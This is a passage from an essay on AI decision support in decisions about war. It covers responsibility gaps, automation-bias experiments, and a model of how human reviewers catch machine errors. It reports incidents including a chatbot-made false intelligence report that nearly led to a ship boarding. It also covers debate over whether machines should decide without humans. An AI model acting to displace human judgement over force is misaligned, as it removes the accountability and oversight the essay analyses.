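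American officials of both parties have restated the wider principle of civilian control. Eight former defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff did so in an open letter, *To Support and Defend* (War on the Rocks, 2022). The signatories included every confirmed defence secretary from the Clinton administration to the Trump administration (CNAS, *Let's Stop Being Cavalier about Civilian Control of the Military*, 2022). The details are less settled. Dunlap, a retired Air Force general, went through the letter's principles one by one in *Return to Sender?* (2023) and called civil-military relations an "unsettled puzzle".

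The right to be wrong covers decisions but not facts. In February 2003 the US Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, told senators that occupying Iraq would take several hundred thousand soldiers. Deputy Defense Secretary Paul Wolfowitz called such estimates wildly off the mark, and the United States invaded with a smaller force. The administration had the authority to choose the size of the force, but that authority gave it no special insight into how many soldiers an occupation needs. Similarly, a minister may reject a model's recommendation, but the right to be wrong does not cover having staff adjust the model's forecast until it supports the policy.

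Much of the precedent carries over to machine advice. Better information has not given generals the right to decide, and it does not give machines that right either. The comparison is weaker on what civilians know about their advisers. A defence secretary can guess that air force officers will favour air strikes, and can discount their advice accordingly. Officers can also resign in protest or refuse an unlawful order, and either step warns civilians that something is wrong. Software gives such a warning only if someone has built it in. Kennedy also heard the Chiefs, the CIA and the State Department disagree. If all three had relied on one model, they might have brought him the same answer, and he might have mistaken it for agreement among three independent sources.

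In other ways, civilians can supervise a model more closely than an army. Staff can record every question they put to it, ask the same question repeatedly and test it on past crises. Generals would not accept this much scrutiny. Ministers may find a decision-support system so useful that they stop disagreeing with its recommendations, which is a greater danger to civilian control than the system failing to follow instructions.

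### The responsibility gap

Both the accountability argument and the civil-military precedent depend on some person being responsible for what happens. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when machines learn, there may be no such person. People normally hold a machine's maker or user responsible because one of them knew how it would behave and could control it. A learning machine can change its behavior during use, so neither the maker nor the user can fully predict it. It would be unfair to blame them for what they could not foresee or prevent, and pointless to blame the machine. Matthias used the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that nobody can fairly answer for because a machine shaped the act.

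In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considered who might be held responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime. The programmers may have warned of its limits, and they do not control what it does once it acts on its own. The commander ordered its use but did not choose the particular victims. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow thought that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using these weapons would be wrong.

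The usual reply is that responsibility stays with those who design the system, buy it and order its use. Suppose tests show that a weapon misidentifies 2 percent of its targets, and a commander sends it against 500. Nobody can foresee which attacks will be mistakes, but the commander should expect about ten of them. The developer can answer for selling a weapon with that error rate, the ministry for buying it, and the commander for using it 500 times. If nobody tested the weapon, they can answer for selling, buying or using it untested, much as a driver answers for never having checked the brakes.

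This reply works less well for strategic advice, because nobody knows a model's error rate for blockades that have never happened. But the responsibility gap is smaller here than in Sparrow's case, because a leader who receives advice still makes the decision and answers for trusting a model whose record is unknown.

A more practical problem is that too many people are partly responsible. The developer can say that the ministry used the model for a purpose it was not built for. The ministry can say that the developer never explained the model's limits, and the minister can say that the cabinet followed the best advice available. Each may have a point, so somebody has to define their duties beforehand. Even clear responsibility does not guarantee accountability. In the al-Baghdadi raid, for example, a commander had ordered the attack, but the US military still rejected the injured farm labourer's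 claim.

### The Australian project on the decision to go to war

From 2022 to 2025, the political theorist Toni Erskine led a project at the Australian National University on AI and the resort to force, funded by Australia's Department of Defence. Erskine and Miller explain that most research on military AI deals with how states fight, which international humanitarian law governs, while the project deals with whether they fight at all. The UN Charter governs that decision and prohibits force with a few exceptions. The project's researchers met for two workshops and discussed their draft proposals with Australian officials.

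The project's policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (Erskine), contains 19 briefs from 2025, grouped under four "complications" that the researchers expect AI to bring to decisions on war.

| Complication | What the researchers fear | One recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Machines displace human judgement | Deterrence becomes less stable and conflicts escalate by accident | Tell commanders clearly when domestic law allows them to delegate force to autonomous systems |
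| Automation bias, or relying on a machine more than its reliability warrants | Leaders stop using their own expertise, and then lose it | Make senior officers and intelligence specialists the core decision-makers, instead of technicians |
| Algorithms are opaque | Decisions on war lose legitimacy at home and abroad | Add social and political transparency to the technical kind |
| AI changes how organisations work | Chains of command and lines of accountability break | Create an AI oversight body with experts from law, ethics, technology and civil society |

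The researchers were not entirely sure about the last complication. In the version for the Australian government, they wrote that AI might degrade or enhance decision-making, but in the shorter version that Erskine submitted to the UN Secretary-General, they expected it to make existing faults worse.

Erskine's own brief describes two risks. One is "misplaced responsibility", where leaders come to believe that the software can replace them as responsible agents. The other is "predicted permissibility", where a model's single, confident answer makes a doubtful war look clearly justified. She recommends that governments state explicitly that political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies remain responsible. She also wants designers to avoid human-like features and build in reminders of a system's limits. These measures are sensible, but leaders also need enough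 time to check a prediction. Erskine and the sociologist Jenny Davis warn elsewhere in the report that a state could shorten that time until nobody can check properly. A minister would then remain formally responsible without having had a chance to disagree.

Two of the briefs deal with who answers for errors. The lawyer Ashley Deeks thinks that if an AI error leads a state to use force, the state has probably committed a wrongful act under international law, unless it made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. This makes the state answerable but leaves open which official should answer. Mitja Sienknecht proposes "proxy responsibility", in which people take on indirect responsibility for what a machine causes, advised by the oversight body in the table. In another brief, she and two mathematicians point out that governments often overlook "integrators",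 the people who fit a tool into an organisation and who also shape what it does. The three want rules that set out in advance who is accountable when something goes wrong.

The recommendations differ on how far machines should be allowed to replace people. Deeks advises states not to replace people with machines unless the machines are more accurate, partly because an adversary may forgive a human error more readily than a machine's. Davis wants states to prohibit the automation of decisions on war altogether, which would rule out even a system that met Deeks's condition.

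Erskine also wants leaders to learn that these systems lack understanding, self-reflection and judgement, and that their outputs are "data-driven guesses". People can dispute whether that description is right and how long it will remain so, so the case for human responsibility is safer if it doesn't depend on it. Having these abilities doesn't by itself give someone the authority to decide, since a general has all three but has no authority to start a war.

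### Whether a machine might decide more humanely

Hill and Gerras (2024), professors at the US Army War College, argue that keeping a person in charge does not reliably make war more humane. They criticise the common view that people and machines do better together because they have different strengths, arguing that this fails when the person cannot keep up. They expect sensors and drones to require decisions faster than officers can think, creating a backlog. To cope, officers will approve recommendations in bundles, accept them unchecked, or change the settings without permission so that the system handles more cases alone. Hill and Gerras cite a user of Lavender, an Israeli system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and described having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

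They open their article by asking whether an AI built to minimise human risk might decide more compassionately than a leader who merely uses AI. They answer cautiously that a machine designed to be sensitive to risks to people "may" choose more compassionately than a person assisted by software designed only for decision support. Their evidence is research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which decision-makers saw job applicants as less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. This suggests that machine recommendations can make people more callous, which should be tested in military settings. It does not show that a machine deciding alone would be kinder, and hiring decisions are very different from decisions about whom to bomb.

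Their argument relies largely on speed. War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, which introduces a podcast with the two professors, summarizes their position as a denial that human intuition is indispensable. War Room also highlights a line from the podcast: "If we slow the AI to human speed, we're going to lose." That may be true of a battle between drone swarms, but Kennedy had days to decide what to do about Cuba, and most decisions to start a war allow at least that long. The main exception is a warning of a missile attack.

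Hill and Gerras expose a weakness in the argument from accountability. An officer who has 20 seconds to decide can explain very little about the decision, so holding that officer responsible provides accountability in name only. One remedy is to slow the process down. Where a state cannot do that, the people who set the system's limits have to answer for what it does within them. The compassionate machine also needs such people, because someone must decide how it weighs enemy civilians against its own side's soldiers.

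A critic could go further than Hill and Gerras and apply their question to war itself. Suppose there were good evidence that a machine would start fewer needless wars than elected leaders do. The people who would otherwise die in those wars have a strong claim to be spared, and many of them are foreigners with no vote in the matter. Nobody has such evidence now, since wars are rare and people disagree about which were needless, but that may change. Even then, the evidence would only give the public a reason to authorise the machine, and nobody would have the right to install it without asking them. Anyone who accepts this argument from authority has to accept that if the public refused and its leaders then chose badly, people would die who might have lived.

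### What people in nine countries accept

Some evidence exists on what the public would agree to. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, with 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"):

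- analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes;
- recommending safe evacuation routes;
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications;
- identifying possible targets for future air strikes;
- suggesting options for attack during combat;
- detecting and destroying enemy units without human intervention.

In every country, people rated the three non-lethal uses higher on average than the three lethal ones, and the last use lowest of all. But the last use's average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom (3.89). The survey described it as a defence system, and a system for attack might have scored lower.

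General attitudes to AI were the best predictor of support for military AI. Each extra point on a scale of AI's perceived benefits, such as economic growth and better communication between parties and voters, was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point on a scale of hawkishness. The researchers had not expected that people who saw greater risks in AI would also be slightly more supportive. They suggest that some respondents may want their own country to have a dangerous technology because rivals will have it. The survey collected its data at a single time, so it cannot establish cause and effect.

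Jungherr and colleagues also asked whether people object in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions without human control. This objection had almost no connection with support for the six uses taken together, but people who held it more strongly were less willing to accept the fully autonomous system. Jungherr and colleagues take the first result to mean that the "killer robots" debate has a limited effect on opinion. The result also fits people applying the objection consistently, because believing that machines must not decide whom to kill is no reason to oppose software that reads satellite images. Governments will therefore probably face little public resistance to decision-support systems, even though such systems can shape a decision long before a leader makes it.

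None of the six questions was about whether a machine should decide to start a war, so the survey provides no direct evidence of consent to that. Favourable answers would not have authorised it either. A respondent who ticks 6 gives an opinion on a statement but does not grant a power, set limits on it or gain any means of taking it back. This would be true even if a government knew the public's preferences perfectly. The people the weapons would hit may also live in a country that nobody surveyed.

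Support for military AI was higher in China and Taiwan than in the European countries. Unlike people in China, voters in Taiwan can remove a government that misuses it.

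## What happens when people review machine advice

Governments that use decision-support systems usually promise that a person must approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. The public can fairly hold that person accountable only if he or she had a real chance to reject the recommendation. Experiments and recent military cases give some idea of how often reviewers have that chance and how often they use it.

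Reviewers can trust a machine too much, which is called automation bias, or reject its output more than its reliability warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. Automation bias can lead them to follow bad advice, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, which they call an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that the system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing along a normal commercial route, while members of the crew reported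 that it was descending.

### An experiment with West Point cadets

Horowitz and Kahn had already tested how people use such advice. In 2022 they surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and Russia. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, published in 2024, reports that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence.

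In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course on international relations, and 236 completed it for a tiny grade bonus. The researchers compared them with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback and then ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds each. The picture always showed enough to work out the answer in the five easier rounds, but completely hid one of the three features in the harder ones.

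After giving a first answer, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

When an AI gave wrong advice in an easy round, cadets switched to that advice an estimated 8.3 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the public. These estimates adjust for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and knowledge of it. Their 95 percent confidence intervals (4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3) do not overlap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser that had been extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

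Neither group treated the AI very differently from the human analyst. The apparent automation bias in this experiment may therefore be a general readiness to defer to an adviser. If so, a chain of human approvals would have the same weakness.

The paper also reports that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, at 44 percent of rounds for the cadets and 45 percent for the public. This comparison is doubtful because the percentages appear to be based on every easy round with an AI adviser. The 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, and about 44 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which makes about 519, close to the paper's total of 516. The advice was correct in about half of these, or 258, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, which is 44 percent of the total. In most of those 229 rounds, the cadet had probably been right from the start and agreed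 with the machine. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

They also say they cannot prove that West Point's training made the difference. The academy teaches cadets about AI, and its theme that year was "The Human and the Machine", but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, little better than guessing. People who are guessing have a good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores reduces this problem but may not remove it. The two surveys were also three years apart, and ChatGPT was released in between.

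The cadets were about 22 years old, and Kahn and colleagues want the test repeated with sergeants and officers later in their careers. Their experiment measured only errors of commission. The researchers also always knew the aircraft's correct identity, whereas a minister who reads a recommendation to blockade a port has no known correct answer to check it against.

### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that a machine gets a share *e* of its recommendations wrong, and that reviewers catch a share *d* of those errors. The share of all recommendations that are wrong and still pass is:

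e × (1 − d)

If *e* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.8, this comes to 0.01, or ten errors in every 1,000 recommendations.

The cadets' 8.3 percent understates 1 − *d* because it leaves out people who had already made the machine's mistake themselves. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, then 23 of every 100 wrong recommendations would go to a cadet who already agreed with them. About 8 more would go to a cadet who had been right but switched, so 31 would pass in total and *d* would be about 0.69. The same calculation for the public gives 48 plus 18, or 66, and a *d* of 0.34. These figures are rough, but they show that a reviewer's own skill at the task can matter more than resistance to bad advice.

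Improving the machine can also make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of earlier experiments by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with a machine that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose the machine's error rate, *e*, falls from 0.05 to 0.02, and the share of errors that reviewers catch, *d*, falls from 0.8 to 0.5 because they now rarely see a mistake. The share of all advice that is wrong and passes review is still 0.01.

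A second reviewer helps a lot if the two work independently. If *d* is 0.8 for each, the share that passes is e × (1 − d)², which falls from ten in 1,000 with one reviewer to two in 1,000 with both. If the second reviewer sees only that the first has approved, or checks the claim against the same faulty record, the share stays close to ten in 1,000.

The formula covers only mistakes that someone could in principle identify. An officer who approved all of an excellent machine's recommendations without reading them would let very few errors through but contribute no judgement, so a low error rate is not evidence that a person decided anything.

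### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that falsely claimed a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The claim came from a chatbot. CNN revealed the episode on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026).

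According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, a long summary of CNN's story, a special operations analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The error passed several points where someone could have stopped it.

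| Step | Possible check | What CNN's sources say happened |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst asks the chatbot about the cargo | Compare the answer with the original intelligence | The analyst did not notice the mistake |
| The analyst uses AI to write the report | State how the finding was made | The report looked like any other |
| The report circulates | Have a second person examine the evidence | The claim reached commanders uncorrected |
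| Commanders plan to board | Ask what the claim rests on | Forces prepared to board, with aircraft already in the air |
| Officials re-examine the report shortly before the boarding | Go back to the original intelligence | They found the error and called off the operation |

The second use of AI probably caused much of the harm. A chatbot's answer is easy to recognize in a chat window, but once it has the headings and phrasing of an intelligence report, a commander will reasonably assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that commanders treated the report as accurate. Even the cautious government in the earlier example, which would board only if the probability of illicit cargo was above 0.9, might have boarded because of this report.

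Officials caught the error, though very late, so the case offers some support for keeping people in the loop. They caught it because they examined the evidence for the claim, whereas approving the boarding plan would have required them only to decide whether it suited a ship with nuclear components on board. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that it is not known which checks the report passed before it reached the people preparing the operation.

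Everything known about the case comes from unnamed sources cited by CNN. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, four sources said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were getting ready to board. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool. The Pentagon did not comment. Central Command did not immediately respond, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many other outlets carried the story, but they were repeating CNN's report and did not independently confirm it.

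Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Their letter cites the press accounts and adds no new evidence.

Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* says CNN's sources also described similar errors in the past, and several thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. Some officials blamed pressure on analysts to work faster. The claim about younger analysts conflicts with the West Point result, although cadets who know they are being tested may be more careful than analysts on a deadline. Nobody can calculate *d* from these reports, because errors that reviewers missed are less likely to become known.

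### A thousand targets in a day

Officials answer such worries by saying that people make the final decisions. Admiral Cooper said so in a video during the war, and under American doctrine commanders decide whether to strike a target. This assurance covers who decides, but not how many errors they catch. One of CNN's sources, quoted by the Hindustan Times, said the military had "no real guidance" on what a human reviewer should do to stop strikes on civilians or friendly forces.

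The number of targets makes the question more urgent. American forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). That is an average across the whole force, not the time any one reviewer had. Ten people working in parallel around the clock could have given each target about 14 minutes of one person's attention, and 100 people could have given each about 2 hours and 24 minutes. Staff can also examine targets long before a war begins.

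The 86 seconds therefore cannot show that anyone rushed. Better evidence comes from unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation, who told the Los Angeles Times that the demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise targets.

More recommended targets mean more missed errors, even if reviewers stay equally careful. The number of errors that pass review is the number of recommendations multiplied by *e* × (1 − *d*), where *e* is the share of recommendations that are wrong and *d* is the share of those errors that reviewers catch. If *e* is 0.05 and *d* is 0.8, ten errors pass in 1,000 recommendations. If the same staff receive 3,000 recommendations and *d* falls to 0.6, 60 errors pass, six times as many.

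Lavender, the Israeli targeting system that Hill and Gerras cite, is the best-known case of alleged mass approval. Their example of a user who spent 20 seconds on each target comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants, that the army knew roughly 10% of the names were wrong, and that reviewers often checked only whether the target was a man. By those figures, up to about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking only the target's sex would have caught the error only for the women among them.

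The Israeli military disputes this. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the reports that operators had only seconds were probably mistaken. Citing Elizabeth Dwoskin's reporting in the Washington Post, they say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had agreed to accept.

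Israel's use of a system called Lavender is established, but the time each reviewer took is not. The two accounts also differ on where human judgement entered the process. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders exercised it when they chose how certain the system had to be. A lower threshold would have put more wrong names on the list before any reviewer saw it. Commanders would therefore have decided how many mistakes were acceptable and would be answerable for the error rate, but their decision would not make a brief check of each name any more careful.

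### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, although officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told the newspaper that some personnel knew within hours.

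The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 new walls separated the school from the rest of the compound. Images from 2018 show a football field and brightly painted structures. The main American target database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

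An American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a digital tool not connected to the target database, so the note never reached commanders, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. These reviews added little protection if each relied on the same old entry. American procedure also includes optional target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

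How much AI contributed is less certain. The Pentagon has confirmed that it used Maven in the campaign. The unnamed officials told the Los Angeles Times that overreliance on AI was one cause of the strike, along with outdated intelligence, haste and cuts to the staff who work to protect civilians. The Free Press Journal cites officials familiar with the investigation as saying that some Central Command personnel apparently expected Maven to detect old or contradictory intelligence. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence shows its software caused the strike.

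None of these accounts shows that an algorithm proposed the school as a target. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, but does not say that the school was among them. The Pentagon's report might settle this. Officials say it has been nearly complete for months, but it has not been published. CNN reported in July that the military had also delayed an intelligence review linked to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

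If staff did assume the record was sound because Maven showed no warning, they made an error of omission, a kind of error the cadet experiment could not measure. A reviewer who receives a recommendation can question it, but when no warning appears, nothing prompts the reviewer to check the record. More automation might have helped. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare target records with public services such as Google Maps and pass any mismatch to a person.

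### Mistakes without AI

As defenders of AI advice rightly point out, people also make grave mistakes without it. In 1993 American officials insisted that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship was stranded at sea for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The incident closely resembles the 2026 case, except that no chatbot was involved. It led to only a diplomatic quarrel, which is a reason to doubt a CNN source's claim that the false report of 2026 "almost started a war".

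In a more recent example, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter jet over the Red Sea in December 2024. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a data link had failed for about three hours that evening and that observers on the ship believed all friendly aircraft had landed. Two returning jets carried the label "unknown" instead of "friendly". The Navy's inquiry, as quoted in The Washington Times (2025), concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". But the crew had also wrongly believed that the data link and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft were working, so this was partly a case of trusting machines too much.

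These cases show that banning machine advice would not prevent such errors, but they do not show that human review of the advice works. To find out whether reviewers help, a ministry would also have to count how often they reject good advice. Let *r* be the share of correct recommendations that reviewers wrongly reject. If every error they catch leads to the right decision, and every wrongful rejection to a wrong one, then the share of wrong decisions is:

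e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × r

If the machine alone would be wrong in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers correct a share *d* of its errors but reject a share *r* of its good recommendations, they reduce the number of wrong decisions only if e × d is larger than (1 − e) × r. With *e* at 0.05 and *d* at 0.8, *r* has to be below about 0.042. A reviewer who corrects four out of five errors but rejects one good recommendation in ten would raise the share of wrong decisions from 5 percent to 10.5 percent.

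That calculation treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, which they seldom are. If striking a wrong target is nine times as bad as passing up a right one, the same reviewer does more good than harm as long as *r* is below about 0.38. Whether a reviewer is worth having depends partly on a value judgement. The ministry would also need to know how often people make mistakes on the same cases without the machine, and one shootdown of a friendly jet is not enough to estimate that rate.

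### What Petrov's independence depended on

Petrov, who refused to confirm the Soviet warning system's false missile alert in 1983, is the usual example of a person who corrected a machine. He had only minutes to decide. His success depended on circumstances that many reviewers lack.

Petrov was an engineer who had worked on the early-warning system and knew that it had gone into service with faults. He also expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and this expectation did not come from the system. The operators of ground-based radars told him that they saw nothing. This was weak evidence, since such radars detect missiles only after they rise above the horizon, but a fault in the satellites could not have affected it.

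Petrov was also willing to act on his doubts. In a 2013 BBC interview, he said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers trained to give and obey orders. He thought another officer on duty might have reported the alarm to his superiors. He admitted that he had never been entirely sure the warning was false. His superiors later reprimanded him, officially for failing to keep the logbook during the alarm.

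The staff preparing to board the Chinese ship had no such second source until officials returned to the original intelligence. At Minab, the analyst's 2019 note was a second source, but it was not in the database that targeting staff used. An officer who asks a language model to check another model's report may also lack a second source if both models draw on the same documents.

Petrov was also lucky that the machine's mistake looked implausible. If the system had shown 500 missiles, his reasoning would have favoured reporting an attack. A language model trained on human writing is more likely to make a believable mistake. During a war over Iran's nuclear programme, American officers might have expected to find a ship carrying nuclear components.

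## Dividing the work of planning between people and machines

Petrov could doubt the warning system because he had knowledge and evidence that did not come from it. Whether planning officers have the same independence depends largely on how their headquarters has divided the work between people and machines, a practice engineers call function allocation. They developed its methods for cockpits, control towers and chemical plants, where people usually agree on what counts as a good outcome, so the methods need some adjustment for decisions about war.

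### Fitts's list of 1951

In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on a future system of air navigation and traffic control, in which he and nine co-authors listed what people and machines each did better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) traces the start of research on dividing work between people and machines to this list.

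| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Reacting quickly, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns in what they see or hear | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising | Holding information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for years and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
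| Inductive reasoning | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

A designer who reads the list literally automates whatever machines do better and leaves the rest to people. Several entries are now out of date. The 1951 report observed that nobody had built a machine capable of inductive reasoning (drawing general rules from examples), but every classifier in Maven does this. Databases also store far more than anyone can remember. Fitts and his co-authors expected such changes and warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

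In 1962 Fitts called his own effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". He reasoned that if psychologists understood exactly how a person performs a task, engineers could presumably build a machine to do it at least as well. By this reasoning, a task that only people can do is one that psychologists do not yet fully understand, though they might in the future.

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a description of what designers do, since designers mostly automate the tasks that machines do better than people. It is less useful as advice about strategic decisions because, like Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, it sorts tasks by how well they suit machines and cannot show who has the authority to do them.

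The researchers Sidney Dekker and David Woods made a different criticism, arguing that giving a machine one task always changes the others. For example, an officer who used to write the intelligence summary now checks one. Checking takes different skills and may teach the officer less about the enemy. De Winter and Dodou reply that such critics don't say which functions to automate. This is a fair reply, because a headquarters still has to decide whether a person or a machine writes the summary.

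### Four stages and ten levels

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. They replaced the choice between person and machine with a choice of how much to automate each stage. Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into four similar parts, but their account has setting payoffs where this model has selecting a decision.

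Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale rates the amount of automation from 1 to 10. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the suggestion within a set time. From level 7 to level 9 it acts by itself and informs people less and less, and at level 10 it ignores them. In weapons terminology, a person is "in the loop" at level 5 and "on the loop" at level 6.

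A system can have different levels of automation at different stages. Maven's computer vision, for example, searches imagery with little human help, while its tool for matching weapons to targets ranks a few aircraft for the user to choose from. Parasuraman and his co-authors advise designers to consider first how a proposed level would affect people's workload, awareness and skill, and then how reliable the machine is and how much harm a bad decision would do.

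Experimental evidence supports treating the stages differently. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but also made people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. Software that sorts reports therefore needs different precautions from software that recommends a plan, even if one language model does both. Such experiments usually have people operate simulated equipment, so they are only indirect evidence about generals and ministers.

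The scale has a weakness when applied to strategy, because it assumes that a computer can offer a complete set of options. Robert Kennedy's list of October 1962 left out the missile trade that became part of the settlement. A level 3 tool that leaves out such an option could affect the decision more than a level 4 tool that recommends one plan but shows all the others.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave operators the rest, "an arbitrary collection of tasks." One of these is taking over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the everyday work that would have kept the operator in practice.

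Watching the machine is hard too. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge also pointed out that managers install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check those decisions. The computer takes more factors into account than the operator can follow in real time, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. But the managers automated the task because they did not trust that judgement. She concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

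This argument applies only partly to strategy. A minister cannot recalculate a forecast that a blockade will hold, and may be no better able than the plant operator to tell whether the forecast is right. But deciding whether the blockade's likely results are acceptable is a value judgement, and it remains the minister's task even when someone or something else forecasts better.

Two of Bainbridge's other observations apply more directly to planning. Plant operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A commander who first sees a problem as three finished options has had no such chance to get a feel for it. Bainbridge also worried that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. Today's senior planners likewise learned to plan before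 language models could draft an order.

*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend on complex technology and concluded that the ironies persisted even though the technology had become faster and more reliable. In aviation, a design standard from the FAA, the American regulator, requires systems to give users an active role with meaningful tasks at every level of automation, because passive users may respond more slowly in emergencies and gradually lose their skills.

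Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to any failure that leaves only seconds to act. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. She did not conclude that designers should automate less, but she thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they were not under time pressure. Most strategic planning allows more time than a reactor fault does.

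### The seven steps of joint planning

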